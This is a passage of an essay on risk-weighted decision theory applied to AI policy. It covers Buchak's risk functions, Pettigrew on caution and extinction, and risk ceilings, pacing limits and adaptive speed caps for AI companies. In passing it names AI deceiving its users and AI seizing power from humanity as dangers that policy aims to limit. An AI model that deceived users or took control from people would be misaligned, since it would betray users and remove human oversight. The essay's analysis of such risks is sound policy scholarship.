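Buchak describes a student choosing between music school and law school. For this student, success in music has a utility of 10, success in law has a utility of 1, and failure in either has a utility of 0. The chance of success is 10% in music and 99% in law, so music has the slightly higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99. Buchak thinks a reasonable person could still prefer law, because people get only one life and may care more about making sure it does not go badly.

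To allow for this, her theory starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that much. If the utilities from worst to best are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the score is

x₁ + r(chance of x₂ or better) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(chance of x₃ or better) × (x₃ − x₂) + …

The risk function, r, turns chances into weights. It never falls as the chance rises, and it equals 0 when the chance is 0 and 1 when the chance is 1. If r(p) = p, the score is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives law a score of 0.99² × 1 = 0.98 and music a score of 0.1² × 10 = 0.1.

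If we treat the outcome scale as utility, we can score the four policies in the same way. Pace is certain to reach at least 0, with a 99% chance of reaching at least 120 and a 20% chance of gaining another 280 to reach 400. With r(p) = p², it scores 0.99² × 120 + 0.2² × 280, or about 129. Race scores 0.8² × 400 = 256. Raising Pace's best outcome from 400 to 500 would add 4 points to its score, compared with 20 under ordinary expected utility.

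The table uses r(p) = p^k, where a higher k means more caution.

| k | Halt | Limit | Pace | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra caution) | 99.1 | 114 | 174.8 | 320 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 108.3 | 128.8 | 256 |
| 5 | 95.6 | 92.9 | 114.2 | 131.1 |
| 6 | 94.7 | 88.2 | 113.0 | 104.9 |

Pace overtakes Race when k is about 5.65. Halt overtakes Pace only when k is near 181, where both score less than 20.

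These are extreme levels of caution. Buchak suggests, though she calls her numbers very speculative, that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. That corresponds to a k of about 2.6, where Race still leads Pace by 225 to 121. Preferring Pace requires caring roughly 49 times as much about the worse half. At Buchak's limit, Race stays ahead until its chance of extinction reaches about 37%, compared with 56% with no extra caution.

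Race does well because its gain is likely. Squaring cuts an 80% chance to 64% but a 20% chance to 4%, so it reduces the weight on Pace's best outcome much more than on Race's. For anyone who finds Race's lead unacceptable, it is probably better to question the value of 400 than to raise k, since Pace already ranks first under Jones's utility function without extra caution.

Expected shortfall is a special case of the same formula. For the worst 5% of cases, r(p) is 0 for any chance up to 95% and then rises in a straight line to 1. Pace's 99% chance of reaching 120 gets a weight of 0.8, which gives the same score of 96 as before. This version ignores the better half of cases, so it goes far beyond what Buchak considers reasonable. She rejects maximin for a similar reason.

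Extra caution also makes less sense for gambles that a planner can pool. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, considers an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. A cautious person might refuse one such gamble, but 100 independent ones have an expected gain of $5,000 and only a 0.04% chance of an overall loss. He concludes that long-term planners should accept more risky policies, provided they can stop an experiment that goes wrong. This is a good argument for trying out AI in hospitals or schools, but not for risking extinction.

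### The independence axiom

The usual objection to risk weighting is that it violates the independence axiom, one of the conditions for consistent choice that underlie expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a choice between two gambles should not depend on anything the gambles share. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which most people violate it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes his example. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

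In both choices, the person can trade an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. The choices differ only in the remaining 89% of cases, when the person gets $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Risk weighting can explain why someone would refuse the trade in one choice and accept it in the other, but no set of utilities can.

The same thing can happen with AI policies. At k = 6, a planner prefers Pace to Race by 113 to 105. Suppose there is an even chance that somebody soon discovers how to make AI safe, and that the world will then reach 400 under either policy. The choice of policy matters only if nobody makes the discovery, but the planner now prefers Race by 213 to 130. If the discovery never comes, the planner will regret choosing Race, and a race may be hard to stop by then. The full score based on below-target semivariance can't produce this reversal,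 because it is an expected utility.

Defenders of risk weighting reply that an outcome that two gambles share can matter, because it changes each gamble as a whole. Accepting the trade means giving up a guarantee in Allais's first choice but not in his second. Similarly, an even chance of a discovery cuts Race's danger from 20% to 10%, which makes caution less pressing. This explains why the planner's preference changes, but it doesn't help a planner who is stuck with Race after learning that the discovery has failed.

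Philosophers still disagree about whether this makes risk weighting irrational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2020), Buchak defends her theory against Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who had argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Pettigrew now accepts, in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), that rational people can have many different attitudes to risk.

### Choosing for other people

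If reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, someone who chooses for others has to decide whose attitude to risk to use. Buchak proposes the Risk Principle, under which the chooser should use the other person's attitude if it is known, and otherwise assume that the person is as cautious as a reasonable person can be. For example, a carpool driver who finds that the rear seatbelts are broken would need the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Buchak admits that she does not know why complaints about too much risk should count for more than complaints about too little.

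Buchak uses the principle to argue for strict climate policy. In her example, unrestricted emissions carry a 5% chance of severe warming, with a utility of −10,000 for future people, and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500 to them. Limits on emissions reduce the chance of severe warming to 1% but lower the value of the good outcome to 0. Expected utility favours unrestricted emissions, which score −25 against −100 for limits. With r(p) = p^2.5, which is about as cautious as Buchak thinks reasonable, limits score higher, at −248 against −764. She argues that because we can't ask future people how cautious they are, we should assume they would want the limits.

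The same level of caution still favours Race over Pace. In the climate example, the possible gain is a twentieth of the possible loss, whereas Race's gain over today's world is three times the loss from extinction. Buchak leaves open what to do when a policy might be either wonderful for people alive now or terrible for people in the future, and many people see AI this way.

Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that caution is the right default even for AI systems that act on behalf of individual users. An AI financial adviser that is too cautious for its client makes losses less likely but also reduces the chance of high returns, and the client can reasonably complain about that. A patient who dies waiting for a cure that faster AI development would have produced has a much more serious complaint of the same kind.

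Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that the Risk Principle breaks down for the far future. His first point is that a planner choosing for a group should work out what each gamble is worth to each person, and only then add up the results. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so a planner who cares about the total will flip the coin. But if both people have r(p) = p², the flip is worth only 2.75 to each, and both would refuse it. Mogensen thinks that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires respecting that refusal.

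That method fails when a policy affects who will exist. To work out what Race is worth to somebody born in 2150, we would need to know how well off that person is if humanity dies out first, and Mogensen thinks that a person who never exists has no level of welfare. One could count only people who are certain to exist, but the principle would then give little guidance about the far future. He also tests a rule that first scores each possible population and then applies the risk weighting to those scores. In his example, the rule ranks one gamble above another, 6.67 to about 4.56, although the second differs only in adding a person with a life worth living in one possible outcome.

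In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew replies that the planner owes people a justification for the attitude to risk, not for the final choice. Utilitarians value total welfare, but their theory doesn't settle how cautious to be in pursuing it. They can take their attitude to risk from the people affected and apply it to total welfare, even if everyone would have chosen differently for themselves. This is consistent, but the two people who refused the coin flip might not feel that the planner had respected them.

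Mogensen's objection does not cover the roughly eight billion people alive today. They exist whether AI goes well or badly, so the Risk Principle can still apply to them.

### Outcomes below zero

The outcome scale can go below 0 to include futures worse than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship in which most people suffer so badly that it would be better if nobody were alive. Consider two more invented policies, M and N. M has a 5% chance of extinction. N has a 4% chance of extinction and a 0.5% chance of a future at −400. For simplicity, suppose every other outcome is 100.

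| Measure | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of either disaster | 5% | 4.5% |
| Average shortfall from 100 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Below-target semivariance (target 100) | 500 | 1,650 |
| Expected shortfall for the worst 5% (higher is safer) | 0 | −30 |

N is less likely to end in disaster, but its semivariance is more than three times as high. The future at −400 falls short of the target by 500, five times as much as extinction does, so squaring makes it count 25 times as much. N's half-percent chance of that future contributes 1,250 of the 1,650 points in its semivariance. The semivariances and the chances of disaster would be the same if some of the other outcomes were above 100.

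The exponent in Fishburn's formula didn't affect the ranking of the original four policies, but it does affect the ranking of M and N. N is safer than M if the exponent is below about 0.43 and more dangerous if the exponent is higher. The managers who preferred to gamble on survivable losses had exponents below 1, so they might disagree with one another about M and N even if they accepted every number in the example.

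Futures worse than extinction also make extinction look attractive by comparison. A planner who minimizes semivariance would accept up to 12.5 percentage points more extinction risk to remove N's 0.5% chance of −400. If the planner minimized the average shortfall instead, the limit would be 2.5 points.

### Could caution favour extinction?

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, takes this reasoning to an alarming conclusion. Longtermists think the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. Pettigrew accepts their view of what is valuable but replaces expected utility with risk weighting. He imagines a donor choosing between a charity that prevents extinction and one that works toward a peaceful and painless end to humanity. There are four possible futures.

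| Future | Utility | Chance without a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the other raises it by the same amount, and both change the other chances in proportion. Preventing extinction has clearly higher expected utility. It adds about a billion units, each equal to a year of extraordinarily happy human life, because a happy future is a hundred times as likely as a miserable one.

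Mild caution reverses the ranking. With r(p) = p^1.5, the long happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future's weight rises to 15 in 100 million. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, so the donor should support the charity that works toward extinction. The ranking reverses once k exceeds about 1.4, which is well within Buchak's limit of about 2.6. Preferring Pace to Race took a much higher k, 5.65, because risk weighting hardly affects a gain with an 80% chance but nearly eliminates one with a chance of 1 in 100,000.

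Pettigrew's result depends heavily on the probability of a long miserable future, which nobody can estimate. At Buchak's limit, the donor should favour extinction only if that probability is above about 1 in 100 million. If it were 1 in 10 billion, no reasonable amount of caution would lead the donor to favour extinction. Pettigrew is agnostic about what to conclude. He expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject the longtermists' values or their form of ethics, but it could equally be a reason to reject risk weighting.

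Pettigrew also extends the argument to people who are not cautious themselves, since their choices affect others who are. His example is a lead hiker in bad weather who can't consult the people roped behind, a few of whom would want to turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) agree that most people would say so. But they offer a simpler explanation, that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. If the reason were a duty to defer to cautious people, giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash might be wrong too.

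Choices that affect who will be born raise another problem. Suppose a parent could have a child now, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious. Or the parent could wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfying life but would grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude favours waiting and the second's favours having a child now, so whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude implies that the parent chose wrongly. AI policy will also affect who is born and how cautious they become, so a planner who tries to adopt the attitudes of future people may face the same problem.

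Their most practical objection is that extinction is a poor way to avoid a miserable future. However cautious one is, it is better to achieve a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future by making good or middling futures more likely than by making extinction more likely. This also holds under a downside measure. Turning N's 0.5% chance of −400 into extinction lowers its semivariance from 1,650 to 450, and turning it into an outcome of 100 lowers it to 400. The small gap between 450 and 400 shows how little weight the measure gives to avoiding extinction once something much worse is possible.

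In practice, attempts to cause extinction could also make a miserable future more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh consider a voluntary end to humanity very unlikely, which leaves methods such as war, engineered diseases or rushing toward dangerous AI. Any of these could leave survivors in a much worse world. AI, for example, might take power from humanity without wiping it out.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also found a strange result in the theory itself. Suppose two planets face the same gamble, a 30% chance of dystopia (−100) and a 70% chance of utopia (100), with an extinct planet worth 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble scores −2, so a cautious planner would prefer both planets to be empty. Humanity could die out now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it stop the gamble on the other planet too. Waiting ought to be better, but it scores −15.5, compared with −2 for dying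 out now, because adding extinction as a middle outcome lowers the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia. They leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon risk weighting.

### Downside-focused values

A person can also give priority to preventing bad outcomes without giving extra weight to their probabilities. Gloor, in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, describes moral views on which people should, in practice, mainly try to make bad things less likely. One example is the view that preventing suffering matters much more than creating additional happy people. Someone with this view can use ordinary expected utility and still worry deeply about the worst futures, because they assign those futures very low values.

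Gloor's main concern is suffering on an astronomical scale, which could happen if humans or their machines spread through space. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth carries on as it is now and a 10% chance of a future with suffering on many worlds. Lowering the second chance to 9% would prevent far more suffering than turning the first future into a paradise. Even a future in which 99% of people are very happy could contain enormous suffering if the population were large enough.

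Under these values, preventing extinction from nuclear war or disease is not a promising priority, since human survival also allows suffering to spread. But Gloor says that people with these values should not try to increase the risk of extinction. Many others care deeply about human survival, and people who are unsure of their own moral views have reason to cooperate with them. He recommends trying to make bad futures less likely in ways that most other people could also support.

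Extinction caused by AI is different because the AI would still be there afterwards. An AI with goals unrelated to human welfare might spread through space and run vast numbers of programs that can suffer, because they are useful to it. Gloor therefore thinks that work on aligning AI with human values is probably good from a downside-focused perspective, but he worries about near misses, where AI with nearly the right goals might in rare cases lead to a worse future than AI with random goals. For example, an AI designed to create as many happy minds as possible could, through a small mistake, create minds that suffer instead.

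Even a 1-in-2,000 chance of such a future could change the ranking of Halt and Pace, depending on which policies carry it. Suppose that AI causes all of Pace's 1% danger and that one in twenty of those cases ends at −400 instead of 0. Pace's semivariance rises from 100 to 220, while Halt's stays at 90. With the full score, Halt overtakes Pace once λ exceeds about 0.58, down from 7.6. But enforcing a halt for generations might take a powerful world government, which could turn into a lasting tyranny. If Halt also has a 0.05% chance of −400, its semivariance is 215, and Pace stays ahead until λ reaches about 15.

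## Rules that cap danger and leave benefits out

Some current proposals for governing AI judge a policy by its danger alone. The simplest is a risk ceiling, which caps the chance of catastrophe per month or in total, however large the benefits. Unlike Roy's safety-first rule, a ceiling only requires the chance to stay below a fixed number, so several options can pass. The catastrophe in these proposals is usually an irreversible loss of human control over AI. That might not lead to extinction, so it doesn't always correspond to 0 on the outcome scale.

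### A cap of 1% per company per month

The most specific ceiling is in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. As an example, the group suggests that the US government could require each leading AI company to keep the existential risk from its work below 1% a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The estimates have to cover the coming months, because waiting for a catastrophe to show that a company was unsafe would be too late.

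The 1% comes from a worked example. It assumes that companies working at full speed need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task, and that this carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group guesses that regulation could cut the chance to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. With three leading companies, 40% over 18 months is roughly 1% per company per month. If the rules also stretched the period to 30 months, the average would have to be closer to 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

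A monthly cap doesn't limit total risk over time. If three companies each took the full permitted 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 42% after 18 months, 60% after 30 months and 84% after five years. A fourth company would raise all three figures.

The example cap is extremely lenient by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, wants proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. The cap would allow three companies a combined risk of about 30% a year, roughly 30 million times Russell's limit.

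The AI Futures Project does not argue that such a risk is acceptable. It suggests, as one option, setting the cap at the level the United States could achieve on its own, then adjusting it if China slows down or speeds up. This calculation leaves out the benefits of AI. According to the think tank CFG's report *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies for nuclear energy, food, medicine and aviation commonly weigh a technology's advantages against its harms when they decide how much risk to accept. An inspector who enforces one of those limits can ignore the benefits because the agency considered them when setting it.

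The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the limit alone. They also favoured several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

### Limits on speed and capability

The heads of two leading AI companies have proposed limits of a different kind. In September 2026, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The essay begins with AI's benefits, including the hope of curing most major diseases within five to ten years.

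*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. The law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

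A fixed waiting period applies to safe and dangerous models alike and, on its own, lets a company proceed afterwards whatever the danger, so it does not cap risk. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which amounts to a limit on danger with no numerical threshold.

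He also objects to treating AI as a dice roll with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. The comparison of Halt, Limit, Pace and Race is consistent with this, since each policy has its own chance of catastrophe.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI gives the same reason for building AI and for limiting it, which is that AI should empower people and leave them in control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

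A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure for such limits, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means better predictions. It is at best an indirect measure of danger, because two models could predict text equally well even though one follows its instructions and the other deceives its users.

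Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework, is closer to a pure cap. It would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, although it also warns against heavy-handed regulation.

### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline together

A strict ceiling could delay AI so much that a rival country takes the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies whether a government can promise to limit both danger and delay. Gan models a company that divides its computing power among three uses. At full speed, 45% goes to serving customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and better AI models also speed up the research.

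The hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophe arrives if it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the best model's capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the 18 months of the AI Futures Project's example. The first term, h(F), is the danger of operating a model with capability F, and it builds up with every month of use. The second, k(F), is the danger of each step to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time S grows by about 0.69. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% means H is about 1.39.

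Slowing down does not by itself make the steps less dangerous, because the company still takes all of them. It also leaves each model in use for longer. Extra time helps only if safety research produces knowledge in that time, and nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan estimates its productivity from the AI Futures Project's example by assuming that a 12-month pause causes the fall from 75% to 40%. At that productivity, a month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

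The ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The deadline allows each stage of development to arrive at most 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's operating hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with all compute devoted to safety, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If productivity is below 57% of the fitted value (17.2/30), no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay.

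Gan's solution is for the company to put all its compute into safety research for 12 months, without improving its models, and then follow the full-speed path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the path uses 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, which is the policy's productivity bound. Gan leaves open whether any policy can keep both promises if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

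| Policy | Productivity (fitted = 1) | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year service value lost | Keeps both promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | none | no |
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% | yes |
| The same | 1 | 2% | 13% | yes |
| Learn for 12 months, then the usual 5% to safety | 1 | 9% | 4.7% | no |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40% to safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% | yes |

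The comparison of 75% with 8% is unfavourable to learning first, because it assumes that safety research is less productive under that policy than under full speed. But under learning first, all spare compute goes to safety, so customers receive nothing for 30 months.

The ceiling and the deadline guarantee much less than the table suggests. A company could keep both promises and still have a 77% chance of catastrophe if its hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months. The simulated risk is lower because the hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time. Gan notes that a cap on the total hazard would limit the probability of catastrophe directly.

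All these figures rest on judgements. The 75%, the 40% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were only 5% to 10%. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, learning first and putting all spare compute into safety would reduce five-year services by 43% instead of 13%.

### When the gains would change the answer

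Gan reports risk and lost services separately and does not convert one into the other. A rough conversion, which is not in Gan's paper, is to count a catastrophe as the loss of all five-year service value. If full-speed services are worth 100 when nothing goes wrong, the expected values are:

full speed: 0.25 × 100 = 25

learn first: 0.92 × 87 = 80

Learning first wins easily even without extra weight on bad outcomes. The calculation slightly exaggerates the loss because customers would receive some services before the catastrophe, but the first two years account for only about 7% of the five-year total at full speed.

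A shorter horizon reverses the result. Customers get nothing in the first two years of the learn-first policy, so its value over that period is zero, and full speed is better at any risk below 100%. A company that cares mainly about the next two years of revenue would therefore need outside pressure to choose the learn-first policy, even if it accepted the 75% estimate.

If the learn-first figures stay fixed at 8% and 13%, full speed has the higher five-year value only when its risk is below about 20%. A planner who counts only the danger would choose to learn first whenever the full-speed risk is above 8%. The two methods therefore disagree when that risk is between 8% and about 20%.

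Keeping the other policy's hazard fixed at 8% is a little artificial, because whatever makes full speed safer would probably make that policy safer too. If both hazards shrink in proportion, the dividing line falls from 20% to about 14%. Full speed has the higher five-year value at the survey medians of 5% to 10%, but the downside-only planner prefers to learn first however small the danger becomes.

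Counting later generations lowers the dividing line. In Gan's model, customers receive the same services under both policies once the learn-first company catches up, so the loss from the delay stops growing. But a catastrophe could destroy everything that comes later, and the table assumes that it does.

| Value after the first five years, as a multiple of the five-year total | Full speed wins below this risk, if the other policy's risk stays at 8% | Full speed wins below this risk, if both hazards shrink together |
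|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14% |
| 1 | 14% | 7% |
| 9 | 9% | 1.4% |

As the future becomes more valuable, the first threshold approaches 8% and the second approaches zero, so expected value and the downside-only rule agree in more cases. This happens because the model's only benefit from going faster is a limited amount of service. That benefit leaves out the people who would die during the delay, and those deaths are Bostrom's reason for keeping pauses short.

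The two methods can also lead to different amounts of caution. At the fitted productivity, learning for 12 months and giving all spare compute to safety leaves a 2% risk and has a five-year value of 0.98 × 87, or about 85. Learning for 7.5 months leaves an 8% risk but has a value of about 88. A downside-only planner therefore chooses 12 months, while someone who maximizes expected value chooses 7.5 months unless the years after the first five are worth more than about half as much as those five.

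### Whether a cap rewards doing nothing

The usual objection to a rule that only caps danger is that the easiest way to comply is to stop developing AI altogether. A company that does so will pass almost any risk assessment, and the rule doesn't count the cures it might have found.

This objection is stronger against minimizing danger than against capping it. If the limit on total risk is 1%, both Halt and Pace meet it, and a company that wants to profit from AI will choose Pace, so benefits still affect the choice even though the rule leaves them out. The AI Futures Project expects companies under its cap to advance whenever they have a strong case that doing so is safe.

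Inaction is more likely if the people who set the limit gain nothing from AI. A regulator might take the blame for a catastrophe but not for a cure that was never developed, and would then have a reason to keep tightening the cap until only Halt qualifies. Russell's standard might stop development altogether for now, since he says companies admit the risk could be between one in ten and one in three.

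A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program can reduce its safety cost by no longer doing the task. For this reason, Tetteh and Fleming, in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (October 2026), judged the safety of simulated robots together with their success at the task. They measured safety by expected shortfall, the average cost of the worst 10% of attempts. The limit was 25 units, where a unit might be one moment of contact with a hazard. A program with a cost of zero in 90 attempts and 100 in another ten has an average cost of only 10, but its worst tenth averages 100.

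Tetteh and Fleming first tested five standard training methods on three navigation tasks, with 100 attempts for each trained program. No method met the cost limit in the worst tenth of attempts, and average costs there were 4.4 to 18.2 times too high. On one task, three methods scored about 25 for performance, with average costs of around 50. Another method averaged a cost of 19, which was below the limit, but it scored only 2.9 for performance and its worst tenth of attempts still averaged 139.

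The programs were still unsafe when tested on the same task with four stronger kinds of constraint. As the penalty for cost increased, performance fell toward zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

The results were much better for simulated running, where the cost came from exceeding a speed limit. On the two running tasks where the worst attempts had the highest costs, several methods met the limit without losing performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control works when a program can reliably produce attempts that are both safe and successful. In the navigation tasks, safe attempts were either rare or achieved little.

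The study gives a reason to consider safety and benefits together when judging a cap, although it does not address the probability of an AI catastrophe. If companies have no way to build AI that is both safe and useful, tightening the cap will sacrifice the benefits and may not remove the danger. Similarly, in Gan's model, if safety research produces no knowledge, rules that reserve most compute for customers and safety research raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because they leave dangerous models in use for longer.

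### Why a regulator might still prefer a cap

One argument for ignoring benefits is that they are easy to overstate, especially for companies that profit from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If a rule weighed danger against benefits, a company could win permission by promising more benefits. Even with a penalty for danger, Race can rank above Pace if Race's good outcome is valuable enough, and nobody could prove that it isn't. A cap on danger removes the reward for such promises, though companies would still have a reason to understate the danger.

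Setting the cap too high is also a worse error than setting it too low, because the government may never be able to correct it. If the cap is too low, the government loses some benefits until it raises the cap. This argument is weaker when the lost benefits include lives, because those losses are permanent too.

Limits are also easier to enforce, some more than others. To apply a risk ceiling, an official has to estimate only the danger, without also estimating the benefits and deciding how much danger they justify. That estimate is still a judgement, and the AI Futures Project warns that companies would pressure assessors and that a hostile government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked. Auditors can more easily check whether a company uses, say, 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for published safety research.

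Gan shows that rules about compute fix how fast capability grows, so the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A ceiling fixes the risk itself, so the delay depends on that productivity instead. In Gan's simulations, the delay is 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter, far longer than the year the deadline allows.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) offers a more formal argument for a limit. In its model, a technology is either beneficial or dangerous, and a firm decides how far to develop it. Both the firm and the regulator can learn about the technology by developing it further or by waiting, but they can't undo development. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

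Suppose a step is worth 10 points to society if the technology is beneficial and −40 if it is dangerous, while the firm gains 10 in the first case and loses 10 in the second. The firm will go ahead if the chance of danger is below 50%, but society is better off on average only if that chance is below 20%. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may go at each date and changes with the evidence. The regulator sets the cap at how far it would choose to go itself, given what it knows.

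If the firm knows no more than the regulator, it will go up to the cap, and society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm has private evidence that the chance of danger is 60%, it will hold back, and society benefits, since any danger that deters the firm should have deterred society sooner. The firm's private knowledge can't make the result worse than the regulator's choice. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees more than the cap when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. They also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, the cap is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

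The "worst case" in this proof refers to the firm's knowledge and motives, not the worst thing the technology could do. Koh and Sanguanmoo base the cap on society's expected payoff, which includes the gains. In the example, if the chance of danger is 10% given the evidence, the step is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points to society on average, so the regulator should allow it. A regulator who minimized danger alone would forbid the step even if the chance were 1%.
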